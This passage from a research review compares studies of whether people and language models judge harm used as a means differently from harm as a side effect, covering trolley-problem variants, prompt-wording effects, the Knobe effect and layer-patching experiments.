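An earlier version of the project shows why the stories needed careful matching. In *Off The Rails*, a 2023 workshop paper, Fränken, Khawaja and colleagues had GPT-4 write the means and side-effect versions in a single response. Two of the researchers checked the results and judged that about 90% had the intended structure. But in the ten scenarios used with participants, five lab members rated the harm at 4.10 out of 5 on average when it was a means and only 2.80 when it was a side effect. They rated the good outcomes at 4.40 and 3.10 respectively. For example, a military strategist in one means story orders the killing of a child to get a mission approved, while the harm in one side-effect story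 is that a new teaching programme makes kindergarten children more tired.

For the 2024 version, Fränken and colleagues split the writing into two stages because GPT-4 could not reliably distinguish means from side effects when it wrote both in one response. In the first stage, GPT-4 wrote the means and side-effect versions in response to separate requests, and a person checked them. In the second stage, GPT-4 added the sentences about evitability and action. The checker therefore reviewed two versions of each scenario instead of eight.

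Fränken and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for mild and severe versions of the outcomes, then had 80 people rate how good or bad the outcomes were in ten scenarios. People rated severe harms 1.42 points worse than mild ones on a seven-point scale, but their ratings showed no credible difference between harms used as a means and harms that were side effects. The main experiment used only the mild versions because the researchers had found that severe harm could mask the effects of all other factors.

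### How people rated the stories

In the main experiment, 100 people each read 16 stories, which gave 20 ratings for each of the 80 stories. They rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that the act was morally permissible and that the agent intended the negative outcome. The table gives the differences in average ratings, with 95% credible intervals. Given the data and the statistical model, each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true difference.

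| Comparison | Permissibility | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| Means minus side effect | -0.09 (-0.16 to -0.03) | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
| Evitable minus inevitable | -0.24 (-0.31 to -0.18) | 0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) |
| Acting minus failing to act | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.15) | 0.03 (-0.06 to 0.11) |

People judged an act slightly less permissible when the harm was a means, and were more inclined to say that the agent intended it. Both differences are in the direction double effect predicts. But the drop in permissibility was only about 2% of the scale's range, compared with an average of about 8% in the stories Cushman and colleagues used.

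Whether the harm was avoidable affected both ratings more than the role of the harm did. Avoidability lowered permissibility by about 0.7 points for each point it added to intention, compared with about 0.5 for the role of the harm. If people's verdicts depended only on the intention they attributed, the two ratios would be equal. The intervals are too wide to show that they differ, but people have reason to object less to a harm that would have happened anyway, whatever the agent intended.

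The last row of the table compares acting with failing to act. Fränken and colleagues expected people to judge acting more harshly, and they report no credible effect. But the interval for permissibility excludes zero, and people found acting slightly more permissible than failing to act. This difference is almost as large as the means effect, so a quirk in how the stories were written could perhaps have produced either one.

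Fränken and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weak effects. In the stories about failing to act, a second person causes the harm, which may prompt different intuitions than a story about an unattended trolley. Readers may also assume that if Noor didn't renovate the park, someone else would, which would make the contrast between avoidable and unavoidable harm less clear.

### How GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 rated them

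Fränken and colleagues gave the same 80 stories to GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. GPT-4 rated acts as less permissible when the harm was a means and when it was avoidable, and Claude showed a similar pattern. Both also gave higher intention ratings in those conditions, although they often gave neutral answers or the lowest possible rating. Neither model's permissibility ratings differed clearly between acting and failing to act.

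Fränken and colleagues published numerical contrasts for people's ratings but not for the models' ratings, whose averages they only plotted. The result is therefore better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. Across stories, the correlations between the models' ratings and people's ranged from 0.44 to 0.58 and were lower for intention than for permissibility. The two models' permissibility ratings correlated at 0.63 with each other. These figures reflect everything that varies between the stories, so a model could achieve a similar correlation without responding to the role of the harm.

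Another problem is that GPT-4 rated stories it had written itself. Fränken and colleagues reduced this problem by fixing the causal structures in advance and checking the first stage by hand. A replication could avoid it by using stories from a different model.

### Is the harm really a means?

The story about Noor is one of the benchmark's means stories. The harm is that residents lose a recreational space and are inconvenienced and disappointed. By the removal test, most of this harm is a side effect. Noor needs the park to be empty, but the renovation would go just as well if every resident happened to be on holiday during the work and nobody was inconvenienced or disappointed.

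This is the problem of closeness again, since an analyst can say that Noor intended the harm if the closure of the park counts as the harm, but not if only the effects on residents count. Noor does not use the residents for anything and would be better off if they were not there, so even Quinn's version of double effect gives little reason to expect a strong reaction to this story. If many of the other means stories are similar, the benchmark may underestimate how strongly people and language models respond when the agent uses the harm to achieve a goal, as in the loop case, where the man's body stops the trolley.

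The two versions of a scenario may also differ in other ways. GPT-4 wrote them in response to separate requests, so they might describe different harms. The harms were rated about equally bad on average, but this matches the versions less closely than changing a single sentence would. By contrast, the avoidable and unavoidable versions of Noor's story are identical except for one clause. This may partly explain why the effect of evitability was larger and easier to detect.

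### The phrase "as a means to"

The wording of the means stories is another problem. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), a poster about the benchmark, shows their template, in which the act "requires" the harm "as a means to" achieve the good. A language model was probably trained on many texts that condemn using people as a means, so it could lower its rating because of the phrase, without working out what caused what.

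Current models associate the phrase "as a means" with trolley problems. When Madur asked GPT-5.5 about the switch case, where the harm is a side effect, its explanation still included the point that the worker was not being used as a means in the same direct way as in other versions.

In Noor's story, however, the phrase describes the renovation, which is a means to better facilities. It does not describe the harm, the loss of the park, which the renovation requires. Nearly every deliberate act is a means to something, so the same opening would fit a side-effect story just as well. A reader who lowered their rating because of the phrase would be making a mistake.

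People read the same words, so the phrase could also explain part of the human effect, though some evidence suggests it doesn't explain all of it. In the 2023 version, the instructions for GPT-4 used different wording. The means stories were to state what the agent "would have to" do to achieve the good, and the side-effect stories were to include the words "as a side effect". People still rated intention 0.33 points higher for means, with an interval of 0.22 to 0.43. But the harms in those stories were not equally severe, and "as a side effect" could also be a cue.

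A researcher could determine whether the phrase or the causal structure lowers the ratings by varying the two separately, which gives four versions of each story. If ratings fell whenever the phrase appeared, even when the harm was a side effect, the language model would be responding to the phrase. If they fell whenever the harm produced the good, whatever the wording, it would be responding to the structure. The simplest first step would be to delete the phrase from the existing stories and check whether the effect remains.

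*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) addresses a similar problem by examining the internal workings of 14 open-weight models. A component that affects a model's verdict on a theft might be responding to moral content, to any judgment about conduct, or just to a particular word. The study therefore compares moral sentences with sentences about matters such as etiquette and prudence. It copies a component's output from one version of a sentence to the other and measures how much the answer changes. Researchers could apply the same technique to stories with and without "as a means to" to test whether the components that respond to the phrase also respond to the causal structure.

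### Why the two projects got different results

Both projects used the same version of GPT-4, dated 13 June 2023, so the difference in their GPT-4 results must come from the stories, the questions or the analysis. The difference in their Claude results might come from the models, since Nie and colleagues tested the first version of Claude and Fränken and colleagues tested version 2.1.

| | *MoCa* | OffTheRails, 2023 | OffTheRails, 2024 |
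|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the stories | Published experiments | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| Harms | Mainly deaths | From fatigue to the killing of a child | Mild |
| Severity matched | No | No | Yes, on average |
| Answer from GPT-4 | Yes, no or not sure | Rating from 1 to 5 | Rating from 1 to 5 |
| GPT-4's verdicts | No clear preference for side effects | No clear effect | Less permissible for means |

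The form of the answer probably matters a lot. If GPT-4 became slightly less confident in its approval, its rating might drop from 4.2 to 4.0, but its yes-or-no answer would stay the same. In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 also gave 20 answers to each story instead of one, which makes small shifts easier to see.

In the 2023 version of OffTheRails, GPT-4 rated acts 0.05 points more permissible when the harm was a side effect than when it was a means, with an interval of -0.18 to 0.29. This interval includes both no effect and an effect three times as large as people showed in 2024, so the ratings alone don't establish whether GPT-4 distinguishes the two. The harms in the 2023 stories also differed in severity, which strongly affected people's verdicts.

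Severity could also affect the comparison if GPT-4 refused to permit almost any killing. Its judgments of the lethal stories in *MoCa* could then vary little with whether the death was a means or a side effect, whereas its judgments of mild harms could vary much more. This would fit the passive answers that Nie and colleagues noticed. It would also mean that the positive result from OffTheRails may not carry over to the trolley cases, where someone dies.

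Familiarity doesn't explain the difference well either. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) tested four models on 30 moral scenarios that were in their training data or close to it, and found that their judgments mirrored people's until the wording changed slightly. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than wrongfully convicted ones, but the models rated the two campaigns about the same. If familiar stories produce more human-like answers, *MoCa* should have been the easier test because its stories came from published papers, but the means effect did not appear there. Models may also overlook the boulder behind the man in the loop case, since it is a similarly small change to a familiar story.

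The two projects may not conflict, because an imprecise study can miss a small effect. In the 2023 version of OffTheRails, people rated acts 0.09 points more permissible when the harm was a side effect, with an interval of -0.02 to 0.19, and the researchers reported no effect. In the 2024 version, the difference was again 0.09, but the interval was 0.03 to 0.16, and they reported an effect. The main change was in precision, although the 2023 estimate fell to 0.04 after the researchers adjusted for how good and bad the outcomes were. *MoCa* was much less precise than either, so its result is compatible with a small means effect in GPT-4.

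A researcher could test these explanations by swapping the questions, asking for ratings of the *MoCa* stories and yes-or-no answers to the OffTheRails stories. If the means effect appeared in both sets of ratings and in neither set of yes-or-no answers, the form of the answer would be the main cause.

### Studies since 2024

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that reran either set of stories on current models or tested those models on new pairs that differ only in the role of the harm, though one may exist. Several studies seem relevant but address different questions.

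*OMIT the Action* (2026) comes closest in method. It presents the same moral conflict once as an action and once as an omission, and measures whether the language model favours the omission. The study finds scenarios on which philosophical outlooks disagree by prompting models to adopt those outlooks, but it tests the models without these personas. The same approach would work for means and side effects.

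*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) tested 15 models and found that most of them strongly rejected instrumental harm, which means harming some people to benefit others. A model that rejected every kind of harm would give the same answers, so this result doesn't show that the models object specifically to harm as a means. To show that the role of the harm matters, a study would also have to include equally serious harms that are side effects.

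In *CORDA*, language models tended to avoid harming anyone directly, even when the prompts called for minimising total harm. The study suggests that a model may seem to follow a moral principle when it has only learned to avoid or refuse anything harmful. Recent studies of the trolley cases have the same problem, because a model that avoids harm in general could also refuse to push someone off a footbridge.

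## What recent language models say about the switch, footbridge and loop cases

Nearly all language models from 2025 and 2026 judge it permissible to throw the switch, and most judge it impermissible to push someone off the footbridge. Their answers vary on the loop case, which is the better test of whether they reject harm used as a means. Few studies include the loop case. Most published figures compare the switch and footbridge cases, which differ both in whether the harm is a means or a side effect and in whether there is physical contact.

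### Five models on all three cases

Madur gave 100 moral scenarios, 15 of them trolley problems, to five models available in April 2026. Each model answered every scenario three times with its reasoning mode off and three times with it on, and Madur took the majority answer as its verdict. Gemini's reasoning doesn't switch off completely, so Madur used its lowest setting. The switch story ended with the question, "Should you pull the lever, killing one to save five?" In the footbridge story, the question was whether to push a stranger whose body would stop the trolley.

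The table gives the models' verdicts with reasoning turned off. The last column covers the five trolley stories where the models disagreed, including loop and footbridge.

| Model | Switch | Loop | Footbridge | Disputed trolley stories permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | No | No | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | No | No | 1 of 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Yes | Yes | No | 3 of 5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Yes | Yes | No | 3 of 5 |
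| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 of 5 |

Claude and GPT-5.5 changed their verdict once the rescue depended on hitting the man, as double effect predicts if the hit counts as intended harm. DeepSeek and Qwen changed theirs only when the agent had to push someone, which fits an objection to contact or personal force. Gemini's answers are consistent with counting lives alone.

But Claude and GPT-5.5 may have rejected the loop case because they are more reluctant to permit killing in any unusual story. Both also rejected the act in "Child vs. Adults", which the other three models permitted, and that story's title suggests that it tests whether it matters who dies rather than how. In Madur's sample answers, Claude permitted even the switch with a confidence of only 3 out of 5. The loop verdicts would be more informative if Madur had also reported results for a version with a boulder behind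 the man. A model that rejected the loop but permitted the boulder version would be responding to something more specific than danger or unfamiliarity.

The question in the stories was what "you" should do, but Madur recorded the answers as "permissible" or "not permissible". This adds some uncertainty, because either answer would have been reasonable if a model treated the act as allowed but optional.

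Madur's set also includes a story labelled "double-effect". All five models gave the same verdict on it with reasoning off, but the paper does not report which verdict. Even if they all judged the action permissible, that would not show that their verdict depended on the harm being a side effect, because they might also have permitted the same harm as a means.

### The loop case in smaller models

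The other recent loop results come from *Revisiting the Trolley Problem for AI* (2025), in which Hatemo, Weickhardt and colleagues tested three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They told each model to answer as a person of a given age, gender and nationality, "with all the typical stereotypes", and asked what that person would do. The ages, genders and six nationalities made 852 combinations. Hatemo and colleagues compared the answers with those of participants in the Moral Machine, a large online survey. The table shows how often the American personas and the survey's American participants chose to sacrifice the one person.

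| | Switch | Loop | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 79% | 55% |
| Ministral 8B | 95% | 96% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 99% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 91% | 27% |

All three models intervened at least as often in the loop case as in the switch case, and far less often in the footbridge case. DeepSeek and Qwen showed the same pattern in Madur's study. In 14 of the 18 pairings of model and nationality, the model intervened more often in the loop case than in the switch case. People from all six countries intervened less often in the loop case, by 5 to 11 percentage points.

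Some of the differences are hard to explain as moral judgments. When Qwen answered as a Brazilian, it diverted the trolley 21% of the time in the switch case and 84% in the loop case. Neither double effect nor an aversion to contact predicts more diversions in the loop case. Hatemo and colleagues translated the prompts into six languages and used another language model to classify the answers, and they acknowledge that ambiguous language could have caused misclassifications. They also asked the models to decide in character, so their figures are weak evidence about what the models themselves would call permissible. Still, the figures provide no evidence that these models judge it wrong to use harm as a means when nobody has to push anyone.

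### How wording changes the gap between switch and footbridge

Nearly all the models tested pull the lever in the switch case. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, told 14 leading models to answer "without evasion". All 14 pulled the lever to kill one person instead of five, and all pulled it when the side track held four people. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), seven models pulled the lever and one declined to choose. In the footbridge case, six of the eight refused to push the person, one declined to choose, and Gemini endorsed pushing. A later Gemini model also endorsed pushing in Madur's study.

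According to the study of eight models, the models' answers reproduced the moral significance people attach to personal force and intention. Two stories cannot show that both factors mattered, since an aversion to physical contact alone could have produced the six refusals.

The size of the gap also depends heavily on the prompt. In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl asked whether models become more utilitarian, meaning more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, as their reasoning improves. They reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini pulled the lever in 99% of its answers and pushed the person in 40%, while GPT-4o, which has no reasoning mode, pulled the lever in 42% and never pushed the person.

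In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Johannes Himmelreich repeated the experiment by sending the original prompts to four OpenAI models in March 2026, 1,000 times per model and dilemma. He replaced o1-mini, which OpenAI had retired, with its closest successor, o3-mini. The trolley prompt began, "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?", and then asked for a yes or no and the number of people who would die. GPT-4o answered yes 30% of the time and no 21%. The other 49% of its responses were refusals or discussions that reached no clear answer.

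Himmelreich then varied the wording, with 100 requests for each version. One version reversed the order of "yes or no". Another described the story instead of naming it, and a third kept the name but asked whether the act was morally permissible. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of yes answers for the switch, then for the footbridge.

| Model | Original | Order reversed | Story described | "Morally permissible" |
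|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 / 0 | 14 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 99 / 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 / 7 | 88 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 92 |
| o3-mini | 100 / 2 | 100 / 2 | 100 / 71 | 100 / 53 |
| o3 | 86 / 5 | 94 / 6 | 94 / 43 | 97 / 9 |

GPT-4o's apparent reluctance in the switch case came almost entirely from the wording. With either of the last two prompts, all four models approved of pulling the lever at least 94% of the time, so the difference between reasoning models and others disappeared. In the footbridge case, GPT-4o never answered yes under any wording, while the other three models' answers varied greatly.

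For GPT-4o, the gap between the switch and footbridge cases is 14 percentage points with the original prompt and 100 when the prompt describes the story. For GPT-4o-mini, the gap is 100 points when the prompt describes the story and 8 when it asks about permissibility. Rewording the prompts didn't change the role of the harm, so none of these numbers measures the models' objection to harm as a means.

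Refusals explain part of the variation. On the original footbridge prompt, o3-mini refused 86% of the time and o3 refused 55%. But the wording changed which answer o3 gave as well as how often it answered. o3 gave 5 clear yes answers and 40 clear no answers on the original prompt, compared with 43 yes and 27 no when the prompt described the story.

A tendency to say yes could explain some of GPT-4o-mini's answers. In another trolley prompt, "Yes" meant leaving the lever alone, and GPT-4o-mini still chose it 91% of the time. Its perfect score on the original prompt is therefore poor evidence that it favours saving the five. It doesn't simply agree with every question, though, because it nearly always said no when asked "Should I push?"

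GPT-4o's share of yes answers to the same prompt fell from 30% on 5 March to 14% on 14 March, although the model version had not changed. Within the first session, the share had stayed between 30.0% and 30.4% in each quarter of the requests. Himmelreich suggests that OpenAI may have changed its safety filters or something else in how it runs the model. The drop equals the 16-point difference between people's answers about Ned and Oscar, so a researcher who tested the switch one week and the loop the next could find a means effect where none exists. Sending both prompts in the same session, in random order, would avoid this.

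The 1,000 repeats don't help with problems of this kind. They measure very precisely how one model responds to one prompt on one day, but they are not like 1,000 participants, and they provide little evidence of how the model would respond to a different story with the same structure.

Forcing a choice can also hide indecision. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 31 versions of the trolley problem, all with five lives at stake against one. The versions changed either how the trolley is diverted or who the people are. The model recommended intervening in 19 cases, recommended against it in one, and gave no definite recommendation in the other 11. In *CORDA*, where it had to choose, the same model pulled the lever over 90% of the time.

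### Models that have been told which rule to follow

*CORDA* can help to show whether a model rejects pushing on principle or just avoids recommending violence, because some of its prompts give the model a ranked list of moral rules to apply. One ranking, called Utility, puts minimising harm to humans first, then harm to animals, then harm to robots. The prompts leave out rules that don't apply, so in a story where only humans are at risk, the Utility prompt includes only the rule to minimise harm to humans.

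The benchmark tested ten models with between 4 and 26 billion parameters, sampling each prompt ten times at temperature 1 and once at temperature 0. In four of the stories, the Utility rule requires sacrificing one person to save five:

- In Switch, all ten models pulled the lever in over 90% of runs.
- In Push, which is the footbridge case, nine of the ten left the person alone in more than half of runs.
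- In Lifeboat, where someone has to be thrown overboard, compliance collapsed.
- In Transplant, most models let five patients die rather than kill a healthy one for the organs.

Refusals, which *CORDA* counts as letting the five die, can't explain much of this, because nine of the ten models refused less than 2.6% of all prompts. The tenth, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, refused 19%.

The high compliance in Switch is weak evidence that models follow the rule, because they tend to make the same choice without it. The other three stories are more informative because the rule conflicts with the models' default, and the models usually followed the default. The study attributes this to safety training.

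Lifeboat is the most useful of the four cases for separating the effect of using someone as a means from the effect of physical contact. By Thomson's test, the agent uses the one person in Push and Transplant, because the rescue requires that person's body or organs. In Lifeboat, the boat is too heavy and the others would be saved if the one person vanished, so the agent isn't using anyone. If only using a person lowered compliance, the models should have followed the rule more often in Lifeboat than in Transplant. Compliance fell sharply in both, which suggests that throwing someone overboard was enough to lower it.

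That does not rule out an additional objection to using people. Transplant differs from Switch in many other ways, such as the surgeon's duty to the patient, so comparing the two cannot show how much it matters whether the harm is a means or a side effect. *CORDA* also tested no frontier models and warns that they may behave differently. A loop story with the same Utility rule would be a natural addition, since it would match Switch in the rule, the lever and the number of lives.

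### Whether reasoning mode changes the verdict

Turning on reasoning rarely changed verdicts in Madur's study. Claude and Gemini each changed their verdict on 1% of the scenarios, GPT-5.5 on 6%, DeepSeek on 8% and Qwen on 9%. Some of these changes were probably noise, because a model's three answers to a scenario differed in up to 7 of the 100 scenarios even when the reasoning setting stayed the same.

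All five models still permitted the switch with reasoning on. Gemini's one changed verdict was on a different trolley story, so it also still permitted the loop and footbridge acts. Claude changed its verdict on at most one of those two. The other three models changed more verdicts, and the paper doesn't list their loop verdicts with reasoning on, but these are in the raw responses that Madur released.

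Reasoning seemed to make the models agree slightly more. On the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed, the average number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. Madur selected these scenarios for their disagreement, so some increase would be expected from random variation alone when the test was repeated. The increase also wouldn't be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study. On four scenarios where the models had been unanimous, one model disagreed after reasoning, and three of those scenarios were trolley problems.

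The effect of reasoning was tested most weakly on the two most stable models, Claude and Gemini. Claude's reasoning averaged only a sentence or two, and Gemini already reasoned a little in the comparison condition. Longer reasoning might have more effect.

The OpenAI results show a different pattern on the footbridge case. When the prompt described the story, o3-mini approved of pushing in 71% of answers and o3 in 43%, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never did. But this contrast is between separate models with different training, whereas Madur compared each model with itself. It also depends on the prompt. With a different prompt, GPT-4o-mini was the most willing of the four to call pushing morally permissible.

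### Famous cases and new stories

Models may also give the standard answers because they learned them in training. The switch and footbridge cases appear in textbooks, blogs and earlier research on language models, and Madur thinks they are almost certainly in the training data of all five models. A model could reproduce the usual verdicts, that pulling the lever is permissible and pushing the man is not, without working out what either rescue depends on. The models seem to recognise the cases. For example, Claude's answer to the footbridge story contrasted it with "the standard trolley problem", which the story did not mention.

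Madur suggests that memorised answers are less likely to explain verdicts on cases where philosophers disagree. That is reasonable for the models as a group, since they disagreed about the loop case. But an individual model could still have learned one side of the dispute. It could also have learned to reject any story in which somebody's body stops a trolley, which would produce the verdicts that Claude and GPT-5.5 gave.

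Himmelreich's prompts offer some evidence that the footbridge dilemma's fame affects models' answers. The original prompt refers to the dilemma by name, and the described version leaves the name out. Both ask "Should I...?", yet approval of pushing was higher in the described version, rising from 2% to 71% in o3-mini and from 5% to 43% in o3. Perhaps the name led these models to give the consensus answer or refuse. However, the described version also states that pushing would save the five, and it no longer asks for the number of deaths. It still includes a trolley, a bridge and a large person, so a model could easily recognise the dilemma without the name.

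Better disguises exist, but researchers have mostly applied them to the switch case. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), a framework for giving psychological tests to language models, includes three versions of the switch case. The first closely follows Thomson's text, including the joke that "Mrs. Foot has arranged" for a workman to be on the side track. The third turns the choice into an airplane crash. This is only a partial disguise, because Foot's 1967 essay already has a pilot steering a crashing plane toward a less populated area. There is also no airplane version of the loop or footbridge case to compare it with, so the gap between judgments can't be measured.

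Using more scenarios helps only if their structure is known. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) uses over 600 trolley problems, mainly to classify the reasoning that models give. In *Comparing AI and Human Moral Reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 12 scenarios from earlier research on people. Both models switched between utilitarian and deontological verdicts depending on the scenario. Deontological verdicts treat some acts as wrong even when they lead to better results. So the models don't apply one rule to everything, but such scenarios differ in so many ways that the switching may have nothing to do with whether the harm is a means or a side effect. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and criticised the field for focusing on whether models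 match human judgments on carefully chosen scenarios. A model that had memorised the scenarios would do well on that measure.

The cover stories in *CORDA* show that the reluctance to sacrifice one person extends beyond trolley cases. But the lifeboat and transplant cases are nearly as well known in philosophy as the footbridge case, so models may have memorised them too, and *CORDA* leaves a systematic check for this to future work.

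None of these studies put the loop case and its boulder version into an unfamiliar setting, which would be the most direct test. Suppose a driverless forklift is out of control in a warehouse and heading for five workers. A supervisor can send it down a side aisle that leads back to the five, but another worker is standing in that aisle. The forklift shuts down when it hits something solid. In one version, the worker in the aisle is the only thing there that could stop it. In the other, a concrete pillar stands just behind that worker, so the forklift would stop even if no one were there.

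A researcher could give a model both forklift stories and the two trolley stories they imitate. If the model permitted the boulder version and rejected the loop, but treated the forklift stories alike, its trolley verdicts would probably come from familiarity with the loop case. If it distinguished both pairs, it would be responding to whether the rescue depends on hitting the person. If it distinguished neither, it might be treating the cases as morally equivalent, or it might have missed the pillar, since *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* found that models often fail to respond to small changes in wording that people notice. Asking the model what would happen if the worker were not in the aisle would help show which.

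## What intentions language models attribute to the agent

If a language model's verdicts depend on what the agent intended, the model should find an act less permissible the more it judges the harm to be intended. In OffTheRails, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 showed this pattern, but more weakly than people did. The models often gave the lowest possible intention rating or a neutral answer, which Fränken and colleagues treated as a refusal. Across the stories, the two models' intention ratings correlated at 0.30, while their permissibility ratings correlated at 0.63.

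Fränken and colleagues attribute the models' lower correlations with people on the intention question to how little the models' answers varied. If a model gives almost every story the lowest rating, the small differences that remain are mostly chance. That could also explain why the two models agreed so little with each other. If they really agreed as closely about intention as about permissibility, chance would have to account for at least half of the variation in their average intention ratings. This is plausible for Claude, since each of its averages comes from only five answers.

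Many of the low ratings may also have been correct, because most of the harm in stories like Noor's park renovation is a side effect by the removal test. But if a model treated the harm as a side effect in every story, something else, such as the phrase "as a means to", would have to explain why it rated the means stories less permissible.

The neutral answers are harder to interpret. If they count as 3 on the five-point scale, a story that a model declines to judge gets a higher intention rating than one where it firmly denies that the agent intended harm. Some of the variation in ratings between stories could then reflect which topics lead to cautious answers.

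### The Knobe effect

Intention ratings can also vary for reasons that have little to do with the agent's plan. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a story in which a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Other participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

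Most people who read about the harm (82%) said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read about the help said he helped it intentionally. The effect on the environment is a side effect in both versions under the removal test, because the chairman would start the programme for the profits alone.

Knobe found the same pattern in a story about a lieutenant who sends soldiers to capture a hill and doesn't care what happens to them. When the order moved them into the line of fire, 77% of participants said he did this intentionally, compared with 30% when it moved them out. Across both experiments, participants gave the agent an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame but only 1.4 for praise. Those who assigned more blame or praise were more likely to call the side effect intentional. Knobe suggested that the difference between blame and praise may cause the difference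 in judgments of intentional action.

This is a problem for the Bayesian account, in which an observer infers an intention from a choice and then uses it to reach a verdict. If the verdict comes first, an intention rating cannot explain it. Suppose people condemn pushing a man off a footbridge because they dislike the physical contact, and then say that the agent intended harm because they have condemned the act. Their intention ratings and verdicts would correlate just as the Bayesian model predicts, even though the verdicts caused the ratings.

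*Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* (Ngo, Kelly and colleagues, 2015) reports some evidence for this reversed order in people, with blame judged before intention. When a side effect was harmful, participants who reacted more emotionally also rated it as more intentional, and the blame they assigned statistically accounted for part of that link. A model in which emotion led to blame and blame led to intentionality ratings fitted better than one in which intentionality ratings came between emotion and blame. But all the ratings were self-reported, and correlations between them cannot establish which judgment came first. Emotion also helped explain intentionality ratings only for harmful side effects. For helpful ones, people gave lower intentionality ratings when they thought the behaviour was rarer.

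The objection is weaker when two stories have the same outcome. In both the loop case and its boulder version, one person dies and five live, so the outcome cannot explain why someone would attribute more intention in the loop case. An earlier judgment about the act itself could explain it, but then something else would have to explain that judgment.

### Fine-tuned models show the effect

Chatbots from 2023 exaggerated the pattern in people's answers. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, collected 100 answers to the chairman story from each of four models. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro always said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and never that he helped it intentionally. Llama 2 showed a smaller difference. The chairman story is famous in philosophy, so the models may have learned the usual answers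 from their training data.

Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, used 80 less familiar scenarios based on the set by Ngo and colleagues, half with a bad side effect and half with a good one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline. He knows it will kill babies and does not care. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether Bill intentionally caused the babies' deaths.

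Raimondi and colleagues tested pretrained and fine-tuned versions of models from the open Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. They generated 283 outputs per model for each scenario, matching the number of participants in an earlier study, and varied the temperature randomly between 0.85 and 1.15. They measured the Knobe effect as the average intentionality rating for bad side effects minus the average for good ones. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

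| | Difference before fine-tuning | Bad side effects, fine-tuned | Good side effects, fine-tuned | Difference after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | -0.05 | 6.97 | 5.27 | 1.70 |
| Gemma 2 2B | -0.09 | 7.76 | 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |
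| People | | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |

Fine-tuning increased the difference in all six models. Only the two largest Gemma models exceeded the human difference of 3.15 points, while the Llama and Mistral models showed about half that difference. The human figure is uncertain because it comes from 22 people who rated 20 of the scenarios. The 283 outputs make each model's average precise but are not equivalent to 283 participants, as Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge.

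*سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب*, a replication with 416 Iranian students, did not find the asymmetry in any of its scenarios. A model that calls bad side effects more intentional than good ones may therefore match the judgments of some populations but not others.

Raimondi and colleagues conclude that the effect arises mainly from fine-tuning. But the pretrained models may have been bad at answering the question. Their average ratings were all between 3.5 and 5.6, whether the side effect was good or bad. Because they weren't trained to follow instructions, they might have produced plausible numbers while making little use of the story. Fine-tuning could then have taught them to use the scale, revealing an asymmetry they had already learned from human writing.

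A newer model shows that this is a real possibility. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) had the fine-tuned and pretrained versions of Gemma 4 12B rate people's motives from 1 to 6 in texts that stated those motives outright. Ratings for texts that stated a motive and texts that stated its opposite differed by 2.3 to 2.7 points in the fine-tuned version but only about half a point in the pretrained one, and Wu and Shi judged their comparison of the two versions uninformative. Raimondi and colleagues could have checked for this problem by including stories where the agent clearly wanted the harm or knew nothing about it, since a pretrained model's lack of a Knobe effect would mean little if it couldn't tell those stories apart.

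### Replacing one layer's activations

Raimondi and colleagues also tried to find where in the network the effect arises. A language model processes text through a series of layers. Each layer adds its results to a running set of numbers called the residual stream, which it passes to the next layer. The values at any point are called activations. The pretrained and fine-tuned versions of a model have the same layout, so researchers can copy activations from one to the other:

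1. Run a scenario through the pretrained model and record the residual stream at one layer.
2. Run the same scenario through the fine-tuned model, but replace its residual stream at that layer with the recorded one.
3. Let the fine-tuned model's remaining layers finish the calculation and produce a rating.
4. Repeat this for all 80 scenarios and calculate the difference between bad and good side effects.
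5. Repeat the whole procedure for every other layer.

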